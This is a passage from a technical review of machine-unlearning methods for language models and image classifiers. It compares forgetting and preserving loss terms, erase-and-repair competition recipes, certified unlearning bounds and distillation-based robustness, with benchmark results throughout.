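The reason for choosing JSD is that its gradient is smaller than that of KL divergence in the first few steps. If q is the model's probability for the next token of the refusal, the absolute values of the gradient over all logits sum to 2(1 − q) under KL divergence and q(1 − q) × ln((1 + q)/q) under JSD.

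| Probability q of the refusal token | Push under KL | Push under JSD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2.00 | 0.007 |
| 0.01 | 1.98 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.007 |

At the start of training, the refusal is improbable and the preserving term has zero gradient. The gradient from KL divergence is already at full strength, so it damages the model in ways that later training does not undo. The gradient from JSD starts small, which lets the preserving term begin to counteract it before such damage occurs.

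Singh and colleagues tested this on real facts that Llama 3.2 3B had learned in pretraining. The forget set has 100 questions about five topics, such as the Cod Wars and the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa. They count a fact as forgotten only if the model fails all 15 paraphrases of a question, both with and without other questions and answers in the prompt. The win rate compares the model's general replies with the original model's, so 0.5 means no loss of quality.

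| Method | Worst-case accuracy on the forget set (%) | Accuracy on the retain set (%) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76.0 | 60.1 | 0.50 |
| Ascent + retain-set loss | 2.0 | 46.8 | 0.22 |
| NPO | 6.0 | 44.8 | 0.27 |
| SimNPO | 32.0 | 50.4 | 0.10 |
| RMU | 12.0 | 59.1 | 0.37 |
| KL-based rival | 1.0 | 51.3 | 0.36 |
| JensUn | 0.0 | 56.0 | 0.48 |

The KL-based alternative forgot almost as much as JensUn but lost more retain accuracy and far more response quality, which fits the account of the early steps. SimNPO did badly here on both counts. The trained refusal rarely spread to related retain questions, with only 4.2 percent of 4,000 replies containing a refusal or broken text. JensUn did less well on RWKU, a benchmark about famous people. Worst-case accuracy on the forget questions fell from 78.6 to 6.1 percent, but accuracy on the retain questions also fell, from 60.8 to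 42.4 percent.

### The price of stopping early

A forgetting term that weakens during training can weaken too soon. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* measures the gap in log-probability between the correct token and its strongest competitor, at the point in each answer where the model is least certain. Across 14 methods and three sizes of Llama 3, the gap stayed above that of the retrained reference model in 41 of 42 cases, so the correct token was still too competitive. The exception, gradient ascent with a retain-set loss on the 8B model, got below the reference by ruining the model's general utility.

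In the paper's explanation for NPO and JensUn, the downward push on the correct token vanishes as its probability falls, while the retain-set loss keeps raising the probability of shared wording. The two effects balance before the model reaches the reference, and longer training doesn't move the balance point. For methods whose push doesn't vanish, such as RMU, the paper assumes part of the mechanism instead of deriving it, so there is stronger support for the pattern than for its cause.

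To fix this, the paper adds a term whose strength depends on the remaining gap to the reference rather than on the token's probability. When the 1B model was trained to forget 10 percent of TOFU's authors, the average gap ended 30.8 below the reference's in log-probability, with some loss of utility. A developer who wants to match a retrained model would need to stop before forgetting went this far.

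### Scrambling the model's activations: RMU

RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) works on activations, the vectors of numbers that a model's layers pass to one another. Li and colleagues pick a layer and a random vector u of length 1, which they keep fixed throughout training. Writing h for the activation of the model being changed and h₀ for that of the original model, both at that layer:

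forget loss = average over forget-set tokens of ‖h − c × u‖²

retain loss = average over retain-set tokens of ‖h − h₀‖²

The constant c sets the length of the target vector and is large enough that the later layers cannot use their input. The gradient of a squared distance shrinks as h approaches its target, so RMU also stops by itself. It updates only the chosen layer and the two before it, which saves memory.

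The random vector has to stay the same throughout training. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) tested a method closely related to RMU on Zephyr 7B. With a fixed vector, accuracy on WMDP fell from 54.4 to 26.5 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. Drawing a new vector at each step made the updates largely cancel out, and the model did not unlearn. The vector's length is harder to choose because activations differ in size across layers and inputs, as *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) points out. One solution, Adaptive RMU, sets the target to β × ‖h₀‖ × u, so that it scales with the original activation. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes this method and a variant that adds a random vector to the original activation. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning*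 (2025) objects that a random direction does not depend on the content, and proposes a direction built from the features that matter most for the forget text.

In the 2024 experiments, RMU reduced accuracy on WMDP's biosecurity questions while leaving MMLU almost unchanged:

| Model | Biosecurity, before → after (%) | MMLU, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
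| Yi 34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

The 2023 recipe that mixed gradient ascent with unrelated answers and a KL penalty did far worse on Zephyr, scoring 59.5 percent on biosecurity and 44.7 percent on MMLU. RMU's average MMLU score obscures heavy drops on the virology and computer security questions, which are the ones closest to the forget set. Li and colleagues also concede that changing three layers may hide knowledge more than it removes it.

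### Is gradient ascent needed at all?

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Gradient Ascent Really Necessary?*, answer no. Their method, MOX, first trains the original model to memorise the forget set even better, with a KL penalty on the retain set. It then moves the original weights in the opposite direction:

unlearned model = original + α × (original − memorising model)

The idea resembles the use of a teacher in reverse-KL distillation, but applied to weights instead of logits. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* cites such work as evidence that gradient ascent is unnecessary.

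No training step in this method raises the forget-set loss, but the method can still be equivalent to gradient ascent. Suppose the memorising stage is a single small step of size η. The memorising model is then the original minus η times the gradient of the forget-set loss, and the formula gives the original *plus* αη times that gradient, which is exactly one step of gradient ascent. The two methods differ in practice over longer runs. Memorisation gradients shrink as the model becomes certain, so the weights move a limited distance. The developer can also choose α afterwards without training again, though an extreme α still damages utility.

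The results are mixed. MOX's best forget quality on TOFU with Llama 2 7B was 0.068, barely above the 0.05 threshold and far from the retrained reference's 1.0, although utility did not drop. The other methods in that comparison scored lower. NPO scored 0.0068, whereas Fan and colleagues report 0.79 for it. Huang and colleagues score the last training pass instead of the best one, which probably explains some of the difference. Such figures are therefore comparable only within a paper. On MUSE, the best version of MOX cut verbatim recall from 58.4 to 0.2, well below the retrained reference's 20.8, and kept nearly all of the retain-set knowledge (54.8 against 55.2).

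### Matching the term to the purpose

For personal data, the aim is to behave like the retrained reference, which produces plausible guesses about people absent from its training data. That favours AltPO or reverse-KL distillation. Mekala and colleagues tested whether an unlearned model can be identified by its share of gibberish answers. When 10 percent of TOFU's fictional authors were unlearned, the test did not distinguish AltPO from the retrained model (p = 0.92), but it easily distinguished NPO and the "I don't know" method. Because TOFU's authors are fictional, a wrong birthplace harms nobody. An invented fact about a real person may cause new harm, and a developer who fears that more than membership inference might reasonably prefer a refusal.

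With copyrighted text, the developer wants the model to stop reproducing exact passages but keep the facts. Writing sensible alternatives for a whole novel is hard, so losses that act directly on the text's own tokens are more practical, preferably ones that fade or stop. On MUSE's Books task, BLADE eliminated verbatim recall and kept more retain-set knowledge than the other methods in its comparison. Reverse-KL distillation also did well on Harry Potter passages without a retain set. It raised perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) on ordinary text only from 11.8 to 12.6, compared with 21.5 for NPO and 1,014 for plain ascent.

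RMU is best suited to removing hazardous knowledge. It needs only documents from the field, not a list of questions and answers, and gibberish is an acceptable reply to a question about enhancing a virus. The forgetting also has to extend beyond the sampled documents, and some evidence suggests that it does. Li and colleagues withheld 122 biosecurity questions from WMDP as too sensitive to publish, and RMU lowered Zephyr's accuracy on them about as much as on the public ones. JensUn is a reasonable alternative when the developer can list the dangerous facts and wants a clean refusal, but its tests so far cover history and celebrities, not virology.

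## Choosing the terms that preserve everything else

Better forgetting terms do less damage than plain gradient ascent, but nearly all of them still need a preserving term. A developer has to choose that term's loss and the examples on which to compute it, and the examples seem to matter at least as much as the loss.

### Correct text or the original model's predictions

Write p for the original model's next-token probabilities and q for those of the model being changed. For a retain text of T tokens y₁ … y_T,

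retain-set loss = −(1/T) × Σₜ ln q(yₜ | earlier tokens)

KL penalty = (1/T) × Σₜ KL(p(· | earlier tokens) ‖ q(· | earlier tokens))

For both the retain-set loss and the KL penalty, the gradient on a token's logit is the token's current probability minus a target. The retain-set loss has a target of 1 for the token in the text and 0 for all others, while the KL penalty uses the original model's probabilities. Suppose the original model gave the correct token 0.6 and a reasonable alternative 0.3. Before any forgetting, the KL penalty has zero gradient, but the retain-set loss pushes the correct token's logit up with a gradient of size 0.4 and the alternative's down with one of size 0.3, even though there is no damage to repair. The retain-set loss can therefore teach the model facts it never knew, or make it memorise a small sample.

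Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, observed this when they made Llama 3.2 3B forget the Challenger disaster. They scored each model on the retain questions from its training and on new questions at the same distance from the topic:

| Method | Target on retain data | Training questions (% correct) | New questions (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 27.7 | 36.0 |
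| Ascent + retain-set loss | Correct answers | 44.9 | 13.6 |
| NPO | Correct answers | 76.5 | 20.8 |
| PDU | Correct answers | 46.4 | 24.0 |
| JensUn | Original model's outputs | 26.9 | 36.0 |
| RMU | Original model's activations | 26.1 | 37.6 |

The methods that trained on correct answers improved performance on the sample but reduced it elsewhere. The forgetting terms also differ, so the preserving term doesn't explain the whole gap between methods. RMU had little damage to repair, because the model still produced every forget-set fact in response to at least one wording of the question. JensUn is better evidence because it made the model forget most of the facts.

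The KL penalty preserves the original model's mistakes, and it can also preserve traces of the forget set. If a retain text about an actor leads the original model to predict the title of a novel it should forget, the penalty discourages any change to that prediction. The retrained reference would probably predict something else there, so a penalty of zero is not ideal.

Pan and colleagues use both terms, the KL penalty for general behaviour and the retain-set loss for performance on a task. This makes most sense when the two terms use different data, with the retain-set loss applied to reliable labels for a task the model must do well, and the KL penalty applied to a larger body of ordinary text on which the model only has to stay the same. If both terms use the same examples, their sum is a compromise between the two targets. With equal weights, the targets of 1 and 0.6 for the correct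 token above become a single target of 0.8.

### Which model comes first in the KL divergence

TOFU (Maini et al.) puts the original model first in the KL divergence, which *Unlearning What Matters* (2026) calls the standard choice. *SEPS* (2025) and *CALIBURN* (2026) put the current model first, although *CALIBURN* cites TOFU for its formula. A reader therefore cannot tell from the label "KL" alone which order a method uses.

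With the current model first, the gradient on the logit of token j is qⱼ × (ln(qⱼ/pⱼ) − KL(q‖p)). The factor qⱼ makes the pull weak for a token that has almost disappeared. In a vocabulary of two tokens:

| Change in a token's probability | Push, original first | Push, current first |
|---|---|---|
| Falls from 0.5 to 0.01 | 0.49 up | 0.05 up |
| Rises from 0.01 to 0.5 | 0.49 down | 1.15 down |

Putting the original model first in the penalty better restores good answers that unlearning has nearly erased. Putting the current model first more strongly discourages junk output that has become likely, such as endless repetition. The two orders give almost the same penalty for small changes, so the choice matters mainly once the model has changed a lot.

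### The first TOFU comparison

In 2024, Maini and colleagues added each of the two preserving terms to gradient ascent and trained Llama 2 7B and the smaller Phi-1.5 for five passes over the forget set. Neither combination worked. When the forget set covered 1 percent of the authors, forget quality stayed below 0.001 in every Phi run and never exceeded 0.01 with Llama, short of the 0.05 needed to pass. Phi still failed after ten passes. With larger forget sets, the models that reached high forget quality had lost most of their utility.

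Gradient difference (ascent plus the retain-set loss) did better than ascent alone but was unstable. Utility dropped sharply as forget quality rose, then recovered as forget quality fell again. When the forget set was 5 percent of the fictional authors, Llama's answers deteriorated most on the remaining fictional authors, less on real authors and hardly at all on world facts. In one example, ascent plus KL had broken down after two passes, and a reply about a fictional author's career ended in "running running running".

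Both terms also used little data. Five passes over the smallest forget set used at most 200 of the 3,960 retain examples.

### Later comparisons of the two terms

Zare Zade, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning*, ran several forgetting terms with each preserving term. Their own method trains the model to imitate a copy of the original whose attention is spread more evenly over the preceding text, which weakens its recall of facts. These are the scores for what the model should keep:

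| Task and forgetting term | Original model | With retain-set loss | With KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU 10%, NPO | 75.9 | 56.6 | 57.0 |
| TOFU 10%, attention smoothing | 75.9 | 73.8 | 73.3 |
| Real people, NPO | 61.4 | 21.4 | 27.3 |
| Real people, attention smoothing | 61.4 | 54.1 | 55.8 |
| MUSE News, NPO | 55.5 | 50.5 | 49.3 |
| MUSE News, SimNPO | 55.5 | 42.8 | 52.0 |
| MUSE News, attention smoothing | 55.5 | 46.2 | 52.2 |
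| MUSE Books, SimNPO | 69.1 | 51.6 | 68.1 |
| MUSE Books, attention smoothing | 69.1 | 58.9 | 62.5 |

The KL penalty performs about as well as the retain-set loss on TOFU and often better elsewhere. On Books, however, it also preserved more of what the model was supposed to forget. With SimNPO, the score for knowledge of the Harry Potter novels was 46.9 under the KL penalty and 36.7 under the retain-set loss, compared with 47.1 for the original model. The retain set there is a fan wiki about the same novels, so the trace problem is probably the cause.

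Wang and colleagues favour KL for a different reason. They fixed NPO as the forgetting term and used their gradient measure to estimate how much each preserving term helps performance on other data at each step. KL helped more than the retain-set loss, and matching internal representations gave unstable results, so they recommend KL as the default.

*Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite result on MUSE News, where the retain-set loss preserved more knowledge than KL. With gradient ascent, the score for knowledge of the kept articles was 34.2 with the retain-set loss and 23.1 with KL, while the scores for the forgotten articles were similar (28.9 and 27.1). With NPO, the scores for the kept articles were 38.6 and 33.3, but the run with the retain-set loss also forgot less, so that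 comparison is less clear. KL is a reasonable first choice, but the difference is small and inconsistent enough that a developer should try both.

Both preserving terms may be insufficient when the forgetting term trains the model to refuse. In the TOFU runs by Zare Zade and colleagues, training the model to say "I don't know" about 5 percent of the authors reduced utility to zero with either term. With a third term, answer preservation, utility stayed at 75.2, although the forgetting score fell from 70.2 to 60.9. *SEPS* describes this loss as keeping the probability of the original answer high on retain questions while lowering that of the refusal. It probably works because it directly counters the spread of refusals to those questions.

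### A reference that moves

A KL penalty normally compares the model with a fixed starting point. Klochkov (2025), in *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models*, lets the reference follow slowly. After each training step with learning rate η,

new reference = (1 − ηκ) × old reference + ηκ × current model

The constant κ sets how fast it follows. The penalty keeps each step small, but the model can still move far from the original over many steps. Klochkov proves that, under certain conditions, the path approximates natural gradient descent, which favours changes that least affect the model's predictions on the preserving data.

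On MUSE News, the most aggressive version, which used a quadratic approximation to KL, lowered knowledge of the forgotten articles from 64.2 to 24.8, below the retrained reference's 33.1. Knowledge of the kept articles fell only from 55.2 to 51.3, but accuracy on MMLU fell from 40.0 to 19.5 percent, below the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options. With the ordinary penalty, MMLU stayed at 39.0, but knowledge of the forgotten articles only fell to 58.2. So the moving reference did not remove the trade-off, and the retain score did not reveal the drop in MMLU accuracy.

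A second change in the same experiments looks more useful. Klochkov computed the penalty on OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, instead of MUSE's retain articles. With this change, even NPO with a fixed reference scored 50.1 on the retain articles, and the baselines lost less utility than the MUSE team reported with the benchmark's own retain set. Other settings may differ between the two sets of runs.

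### Which examples, and how many

No source gives a minimum number of retain examples that holds across tasks. Ramakrishna and colleagues warn that gradient difference depends on the size of the retain set and can generalise poorly to new examples. A large pool helps because the model rarely sees the same text twice. Klochkov, for example, draws a fresh batch at every step. But if the text in a large pool is too unlike the forget data, it can still fail to cover what unlearning damages.

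That damage is greatest close to the forget set, as *Forgetting Has Neighbors* found for linear models. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) confirms the pattern in language models, so it samples nearby retain examples more often during training. *How Hard Can It Be?* (2026) also finds that unlearning is harder when the forget and retain sets are similar in meaning.

Similarity in the form of a question matters as well as similarity in meaning. *Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning?* (Chang and Lee, 2025) compared three kinds of neighbour for a forget set about well-known people. If the forget set asks when J. K. Rowling was born, the neighbours might be questions about another writer, about an actor in the Harry Potter films, or about Nelson Mandela's date of birth. Performance fell most on the last kind, which shares only the form of the question, under all four forgetting methods, and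 it still fell more there when the team reworded the questions. This kind also made the best retain data. Compared with the other two kinds, it preserved performance on questions of the same form better by 14.7 percentage points under the retain-set loss and 7.35 under KL, and it did about as well on the other questions.

Chang and Lee conclude that form may matter more than topic, but Peleg and colleagues' results suggest a limit to this. When they trained models to forget the Challenger disaster, accuracy fell most on other facts about the shuttle itself, such as the year of its first flight. It dropped from 44 percent to zero with ascent plus retain-set loss, JensUn and RMU. Accuracy on questions of the same form about unrelated things fell from 36 percent to between 6 and 34 percent, depending on the method. The two findings are compatible because Chang and Lee's neighbours were other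 people, not other facts about the same person.

A good retain set therefore needs several kinds of example: other facts about the same subject, facts about related subjects, questions of the same form, ordinary uses of the same words, and general knowledge. Peleg and colleagues built such a set and also added reversed questions to the forget set. With this data, ascent plus retain-set loss averaged 45.2 percent on retain questions, compared with 23.8 percent with the simpler data and 51.1 percent for the original model. NPO's retain score hardly changed, but it still revealed only 12 percent of the forget-set facts, down from 96 percent. RMU still failed to forget. The team also paired each retain question with a forget question reworded in the same way, so that the model could not tell them apart by style. This helped every method.

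### When the training data are gone

Developers often lack the original training data, or have too much of it to know which parts matter. Public text can stand in, as in Klochkov's experiments. It covers general ability but may include few close neighbours of the forget set, so the developer has to write or generate those. Chang and Lee had GPT-4o write questions from Wikipedia pages and kept only those the target model could already answer before unlearning. Without this filter, training with the retain-set loss would teach the model new facts.

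Another option is to record the original model's answers. Zare Zade and colleagues did this for real people about whom the model had learned a lot, and used a separate group of comparable people as the retain set. The choice of loss then matters less, because if the answers are random samples from the original model, the retain-set loss on them equals, on average, the KL penalty with the original model as its first argument, plus a constant. Training on these answers therefore also copies the original's mistakes, but it needs no second model during training.

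The ordinary KL penalty does need a copy of the original model, or at least its outputs. A 7-billion-parameter copy takes about 14 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, and both it and the model being trained have to process every retain batch. The developer can instead compute the original's probabilities once and store them. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the stored probabilities take 64 kilobytes per token of text, or about 100 gigabytes for the 1.6 million retain tokens of MUSE News. Storing only the most likely tokens saves most of the space but loses some accuracy. Precomputing doesn't work with a moving reference because its outputs keep changing.

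### Good scores on the sample, losses elsewhere

A poorly chosen retain set can go unnoticed because developers tend to test on examples similar to those in it. After training on the simpler data, five of the six methods that Peleg and colleagues tested still answered 84 to 88 percent of general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 86 percent for the original model. Yet none kept more than 16 percent accuracy on other facts about the shuttle. The word "Challenger" had appeared only in the forget set and became a trigger. When asked for the first repeated letter in that word, the original model correctly answered "L", while the RMU model repeated "Answer". The RMU model reacted to the capitalised word wherever it appeared but was unaffected by "challenger" in lower case.

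In *RA²*, Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern with hazardous knowledge. They put a WMDP question before an ordinary MMLU question and scored only the MMLU answer. An RMU model's accuracy fell from 56.4 to 29.4 percent. Another RMU model could say that chlorophyll makes plants green, but produced "This is a saaaa" when the prompt began with a harmless preface about biosecurity. RMU's preserving term had protected behaviour on ordinary text, but not on harmless questions when the prompt also brought up the forgotten topic.

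Ling and colleagues respond by using the retain data in the forgetting term as well. Their method pulls forget-set activations towards the nearest activations from retain text, which the later layers can still process normally, instead of towards a random vector. Accuracy was 43.0 percent on the mixed prompts and 56.6 percent on ordinary MMLU. Some of the remaining drop may come from the distracting first question rather than from unlearning.

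## Adding noise or resetting weights, then repairing

Fine-tuning on the retain set has little effect when the model already does well on it, so some methods damage the model first. An *erase phase* adds random noise to the weights or resets some of them to fresh random values. The retain-set loss then has a large gradient, and in the *repair phase* the model relearns from the retain set what it lost. The retain set does not restore what the model had learned only from the forget set. It is hard to decide how much damage to do, because too little leaves the forget set's influence in the surviving weights and too much turns the repair into retraining.

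### The 2023 competition

Most of the leading entries in the NeurIPS competition followed this pattern. The original model was a ResNet-18, a fairly small image classifier, which sorted photographs of faces into ten age groups with 96.4 percent test accuracy. Triantafillou and colleagues asked the teams to make it forget about 2 percent of its training images, called the forget set. This set included either all or none of a person's training photographs, as it would with a real deletion request. The age groups varied greatly in size, and nearly all of the forget set came from the most common one.

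Teams submitted code without seeing the images or the models. Each algorithm had to finish 512 runs in eight hours, or about 56 seconds per run, to stay within a fifth of the retraining time. The organisers scored forgetting by how hard it was to tell the unlearned models' outputs from those of retrained models, and adjusted the score for lost accuracy. They later analysed seven of the top eight entries, which are named after their teams.

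### Four recipes

Fanchuan is the only one of the seven that neither resets weights nor adds noise to them. It starts with one pass over the forget set, using a KL divergence to pull the predictions towards a uniform distribution (10 percent for each age group). It then runs eight rounds of two passes each. The first pass, over the forget set, damages the model by raising a contrastive loss, which uses dot products to compare the model's outputs for forget images with its outputs for randomly drawn retain images. The second pass repairs the model with ordinary training on the retain set.

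Seif adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.6 to the weights of the convolutional layers, which detect patterns in small patches of an image. It then trains on the retain set for four passes. Before the last pass, it adds more noise with a standard deviation of 0.005, which leaves one pass to repair the effect. Images from the most common age group count 20 times as much in the loss as the others, so a batch with many of them produces a larger step. That weighting is tailored to this dataset and may not suit others.

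Amnesiacs damages less of the model, resetting only the first convolutional layer and the final layer. The model then trains for three passes on held-out validation images, using a KL divergence to match the original model's predictions. For three more passes, it trains on the retain set with the ordinary loss plus a symmetric KL divergence from the original model, which measures the divergence in both directions. Copying the original model should speed up the repair, but it may also bring back traces of the forget set, as an ordinary KL penalty can.

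Sebastian, at the other extreme, resets 99 percent of the weights in the convolutional and fully connected layers, keeping only those with the largest absolute values. Its repair phase combines a retain-set loss, in which rare age groups count for more, with the squared difference in prediction entropy between the model and the original. The entropy term constrains how certain the predictions are but not which answers the model gives, so it transfers less from the original than Amnesiacs' KL terms do. Sebastian had the best forgetting score of all the entries and the largest loss of utility. Because so little of the original remains, the repair phase is close to retraining, and the time limit cuts it short.

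A developer who checks only the retain set can miss the damage. Seif and another entry, Kookmin, ended with high accuracy on the retain set but low accuracy on test images. Their repair phases restored performance better on the images they trained on than on new ones.

Noise and resets may also have helped because of how the competition scored entries. Retrained models vary from run to run, so unlearned models should too. The competition started all 512 runs from the same original model, which limited their variety; a random erase phase adds some back. When the organisers repeated the evaluation with many original models, they found that the competition's setup had underrated Fanchuan, which adds no noise.

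### Exchanging parts between recipes

If the erase and repair phases worked independently, a developer could combine the best of each. Triantafillou and colleagues tested this by putting Seif's weighted repair phase into Kookmin and Fanchuan, which both normally repair with the plain retain-set loss. Kookmin resets the 30 percent of convolutional weights with the smallest gradients under a loss that combines gradient ascent on the forget set with training on the retain set. During repair, it cuts the gradients of the other convolutional weights to a tenth. The researchers kept each recipe's number of passes and matched the average learning rate so that a change in step size could not explain the result.

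Kookmin improved slightly. Fanchuan got worse, and its results became more variable. The organisers suspect that changing the step size from batch to batch destabilises Fanchuan's short alternating phases more easily. They also replaced Seif's weighted repair phase with a plain one, and its score fell by less than the margin of error, so the weighting may contribute little even in its original recipe. Nobody retuned the new combinations, and retuning might have prevented Fanchuan's decline. Still, the experiment shows that developers cannot expect a repair phase to bring the same benefit when they move it to another recipe.

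Whole recipes do not move easily either. Li, Thuraisingham and Wei (2025), in *MUBox*, ran 23 unlearning methods on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, with the settings their inventors had published. Two of them, FCS and MSG, appear to be the Fanchuan and Kookmin recipes. Each cell gives accuracy on the forget set, then on test images:

| Images to forget | Retrained reference (%) | FCS (%) | MSG (%) |
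|---|---|---|---|
| One whole class | 0.0 / 84.2 | 0.0 / 83.4 | 10.5 / 77.3 |
| A fifth of one class | 93.4 / 93.0 | 98.4 / 91.6 | 84.0 / 83.4 |
| 1,000 from all classes | 90.1 / 92.9 | 99.9 / 92.3 | 87.9 / 84.2 |

FCS removed a whole class almost exactly as retraining would, but it had almost no effect on scattered images. MSG came close to retraining on the scattered images but lost almost nine points of test accuracy. The right amount of damage evidently depends on the forget set, so a developer will probably need to tune the erase phase for each kind of request.

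### Noise that comes with a proof

The competition could only estimate forgetting by experiment. *Certified unlearning* tries to prove it, with a definition borrowed from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much a computation can reveal about any one person's data. For every set S of possible models, an (ε, δ) guarantee requires

P(unlearned model is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(reference model is in S) + δ

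and the same with the two models exchanged. If ε and δ are both small, no test can reliably tell the two apart, including tests nobody has invented yet. The reference here is usually a retrained model that has gone through the same noisy procedure. Two models that the noise has ruined equally would therefore satisfy the definition, which does not cover utility at all.

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks*, divide the work into two steps. The first estimates the retrained model's weights, and the second adds enough noise to hide the error in the estimate. If Δ is an upper limit on the distance between the estimated and true weights, Gaussian noise gives the guarantee when its standard deviation satisfies

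σ ≥ (Δ/ε) × √(2 ln(1.25/δ))

This form holds for ε below 1, and larger values need a correction. Take Δ = 0.1, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001. Then

σ ≥ (0.1/0.5) × √(2 ln 125,000) ≈ 0.2 × 4.84 ≈ 0.97

The noise added to each weight has a standard deviation σ almost ten times the whole distance between the two models. Across d weights, the noise vector has a length of about σ√d. For a small network of 4.36 million weights, that length is about 2,020, or 20,000 times the distance the noise has to hide.

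Everything therefore depends on a small Δ, and nobody can simply measure it, because that would require the retrained model. For simple convex models, whose loss has a single valley, theory gives a usable limit. The loss of a deep network has many valleys, and removing a few examples could in principle send training into a different one. Zhang, Dong and colleagues estimate the retrained weights with one Newton step, which uses the curvature of the loss to predict where its minimum has moved:

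estimate = w − (H + λI)⁻¹ × gradient of the retain-set loss at w

Here w is the original model's weights and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. In a deep network, the inverse of H can be arbitrarily large, so they add a constant λ to keep it under control. They also force the weights of both models to stay within a distance C of zero. The limit on the error is then

Δ = 2C(MC + λ) / (λ + λ_min)

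where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of H and M limits how fast the curvature can change. (A faster version of the method, which approximates the inverse, adds a further term.) M is practically impossible to compute for a real network, so the team sets it by hand and accepts that the stated level of certification is imprecise. They also compared the limit with the true error on CIFAR-10:

| λ | Proven limit on the error | Actual error |
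|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35,078 | 26.5 |
| 10 | 390 | 26.2 |
| 100 | 78.5 | 26.2 |
| 10,000 | 43.8 | 26.2 |

Raising λ greatly improves the limit but barely changes the error. A large λ shrinks the Newton step to almost nothing, so the estimate is nearly the original model. The formula approaches 2C, which is just the greatest possible distance between two points in a ball of radius C.

With a limit of 43.8 and the ε and δ of the worked example, σ would be about 424 for each weight, which would make any network useless. Yet the certified model's test score on CIFAR-10 was 83.04, the same as the original's, so the noise must have been far smaller and the guarantee correspondingly looser. The certified model's score on the forget set was also close to the original's, at 87.8 compared with 88.0, while the retrained model scored 82.7. The certified model still did well against membership inference.

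*Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (2025) does not use the Hessian. It scales the weights down, if necessary, to within a radius C₀, so that any two models are at most 2C₀ apart. It then trains the model on the retain set, limiting the size of the gradients and adding fresh noise to every weight at every step. Ordinary fine-tuning follows. The proof holds for any network and any loss, but it relies on the kind of radius-based bound that *Rewind-to-Delete* (2024) describes as loose. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, tested the method on a small vision transformer. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 88 percent to below 20 percent, and 300 steps of fine-tuning did not restore it.

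They also argue that no such worst-case guarantee can be useful for a procedure much faster than retraining. The guarantee covers every possible starting point, so it must hold for a randomly initialised model as well as for the trained one. If the procedure turns the trained model into a good unlearned model in T steps, the guarantee implies that it also turns a random model into a nearly equally good one in T steps. But training a random model on the retain set is retraining, so T cannot be much smaller than the number of steps retraining takes. The argument applies only when the number of steps is fixed regardless of the starting point. It suggests that a practical certificate should cover only the two models that matter, the original and the retrained one.

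Dolgova and Stich therefore replace 2C₀ with an estimate of the distance between those two. They train ten pairs of models with the same random seeds and data order, leaving the deleted examples out of one model in each pair, and take a cautiously high value from the measured distances. They also divide the weight space into 2, 4 or 10 blocks and add noise to one block at a time. The noise per weight stays the same, but with ten equal blocks each step's noise vector is shorter by a factor of √10 (about 3.2), so training on the retain set can repair the damage as it occurs.

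When the model had to forget one class of CIFAR-10, it classified none of that class correctly, like the retrained reference. Test accuracy was 83.4 percent against 86.1 for retraining, and the procedure took 0.85 minutes instead of 46. This is a large improvement, but the proof now holds only if the estimated distance is right. The estimate also took 20 training runs, which is far more computation than a single retraining, so the method saves computation only if the same estimate serves many requests. A different kind of deletion needs a new estimate. The experiments used small image classifiers, which are very different from a language model with billions of weights.

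### Damaging an unlearned model and distilling it

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) damage a model's weights to stop forgotten abilities from returning. They trained a language model of 100 million parameters on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a second one, the "oracle", on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's output probabilities in both languages until the KL divergence was almost zero. The bilingual model now behaved as if it had never read Korean, but when both models were trained on Korean, it learned much faster than the oracle. A randomly initialised model trained to copy the same outputs learned Korean at about the oracle's speed.

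Even a perfect match to a retrained model's outputs can therefore leave the ability in the weights. A student with fresh weights does not have this problem, but training one costs about as much as pretraining. The team's method, UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), is a compromise. It begins with ordinary unlearning, usually by pulling predictions on the forget set towards a uniform distribution while training on the retain set. It then makes a damaged copy of the unlearned model:

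damaged weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × N

N is a set of random weights like those used to start training a new network. At α = 0 the copy is unchanged, and at α = β = 1 it is completely random. Finally, the copy is trained to match the unlearned model's outputs on general training text. This distillation stops when the copy reaches 95 percent of the unlearned model's performance on the retain data, or after one pass over the pretraining data.

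Varying the noise scale β made little difference except when α was very low, and the method also worked with β set to zero, which only shrinks the weights. Most runs used β = 0.1, so with α = 0.6 the copy keeps 40 percent of each weight's value and gains only 6 percent of a fresh random weight. The value of α largely determined how well the forgetting lasted and how much repair the copy needed.

In the language task, resistance to relearning rose roughly in line with α, and even α = 0.2 helped noticeably. In a second task, a 300-million-parameter model had to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. The benefit there became meaningful only when α reached about 0.55. With α = 0.6, distillation used about 35 percent as much data as pretraining in the language task and 20 percent in the arithmetic task. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as resistant to relearning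 as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data and used 60 to 80 percent as much computation, though the NeurIPS competition's time limit would still have excluded UNDO.

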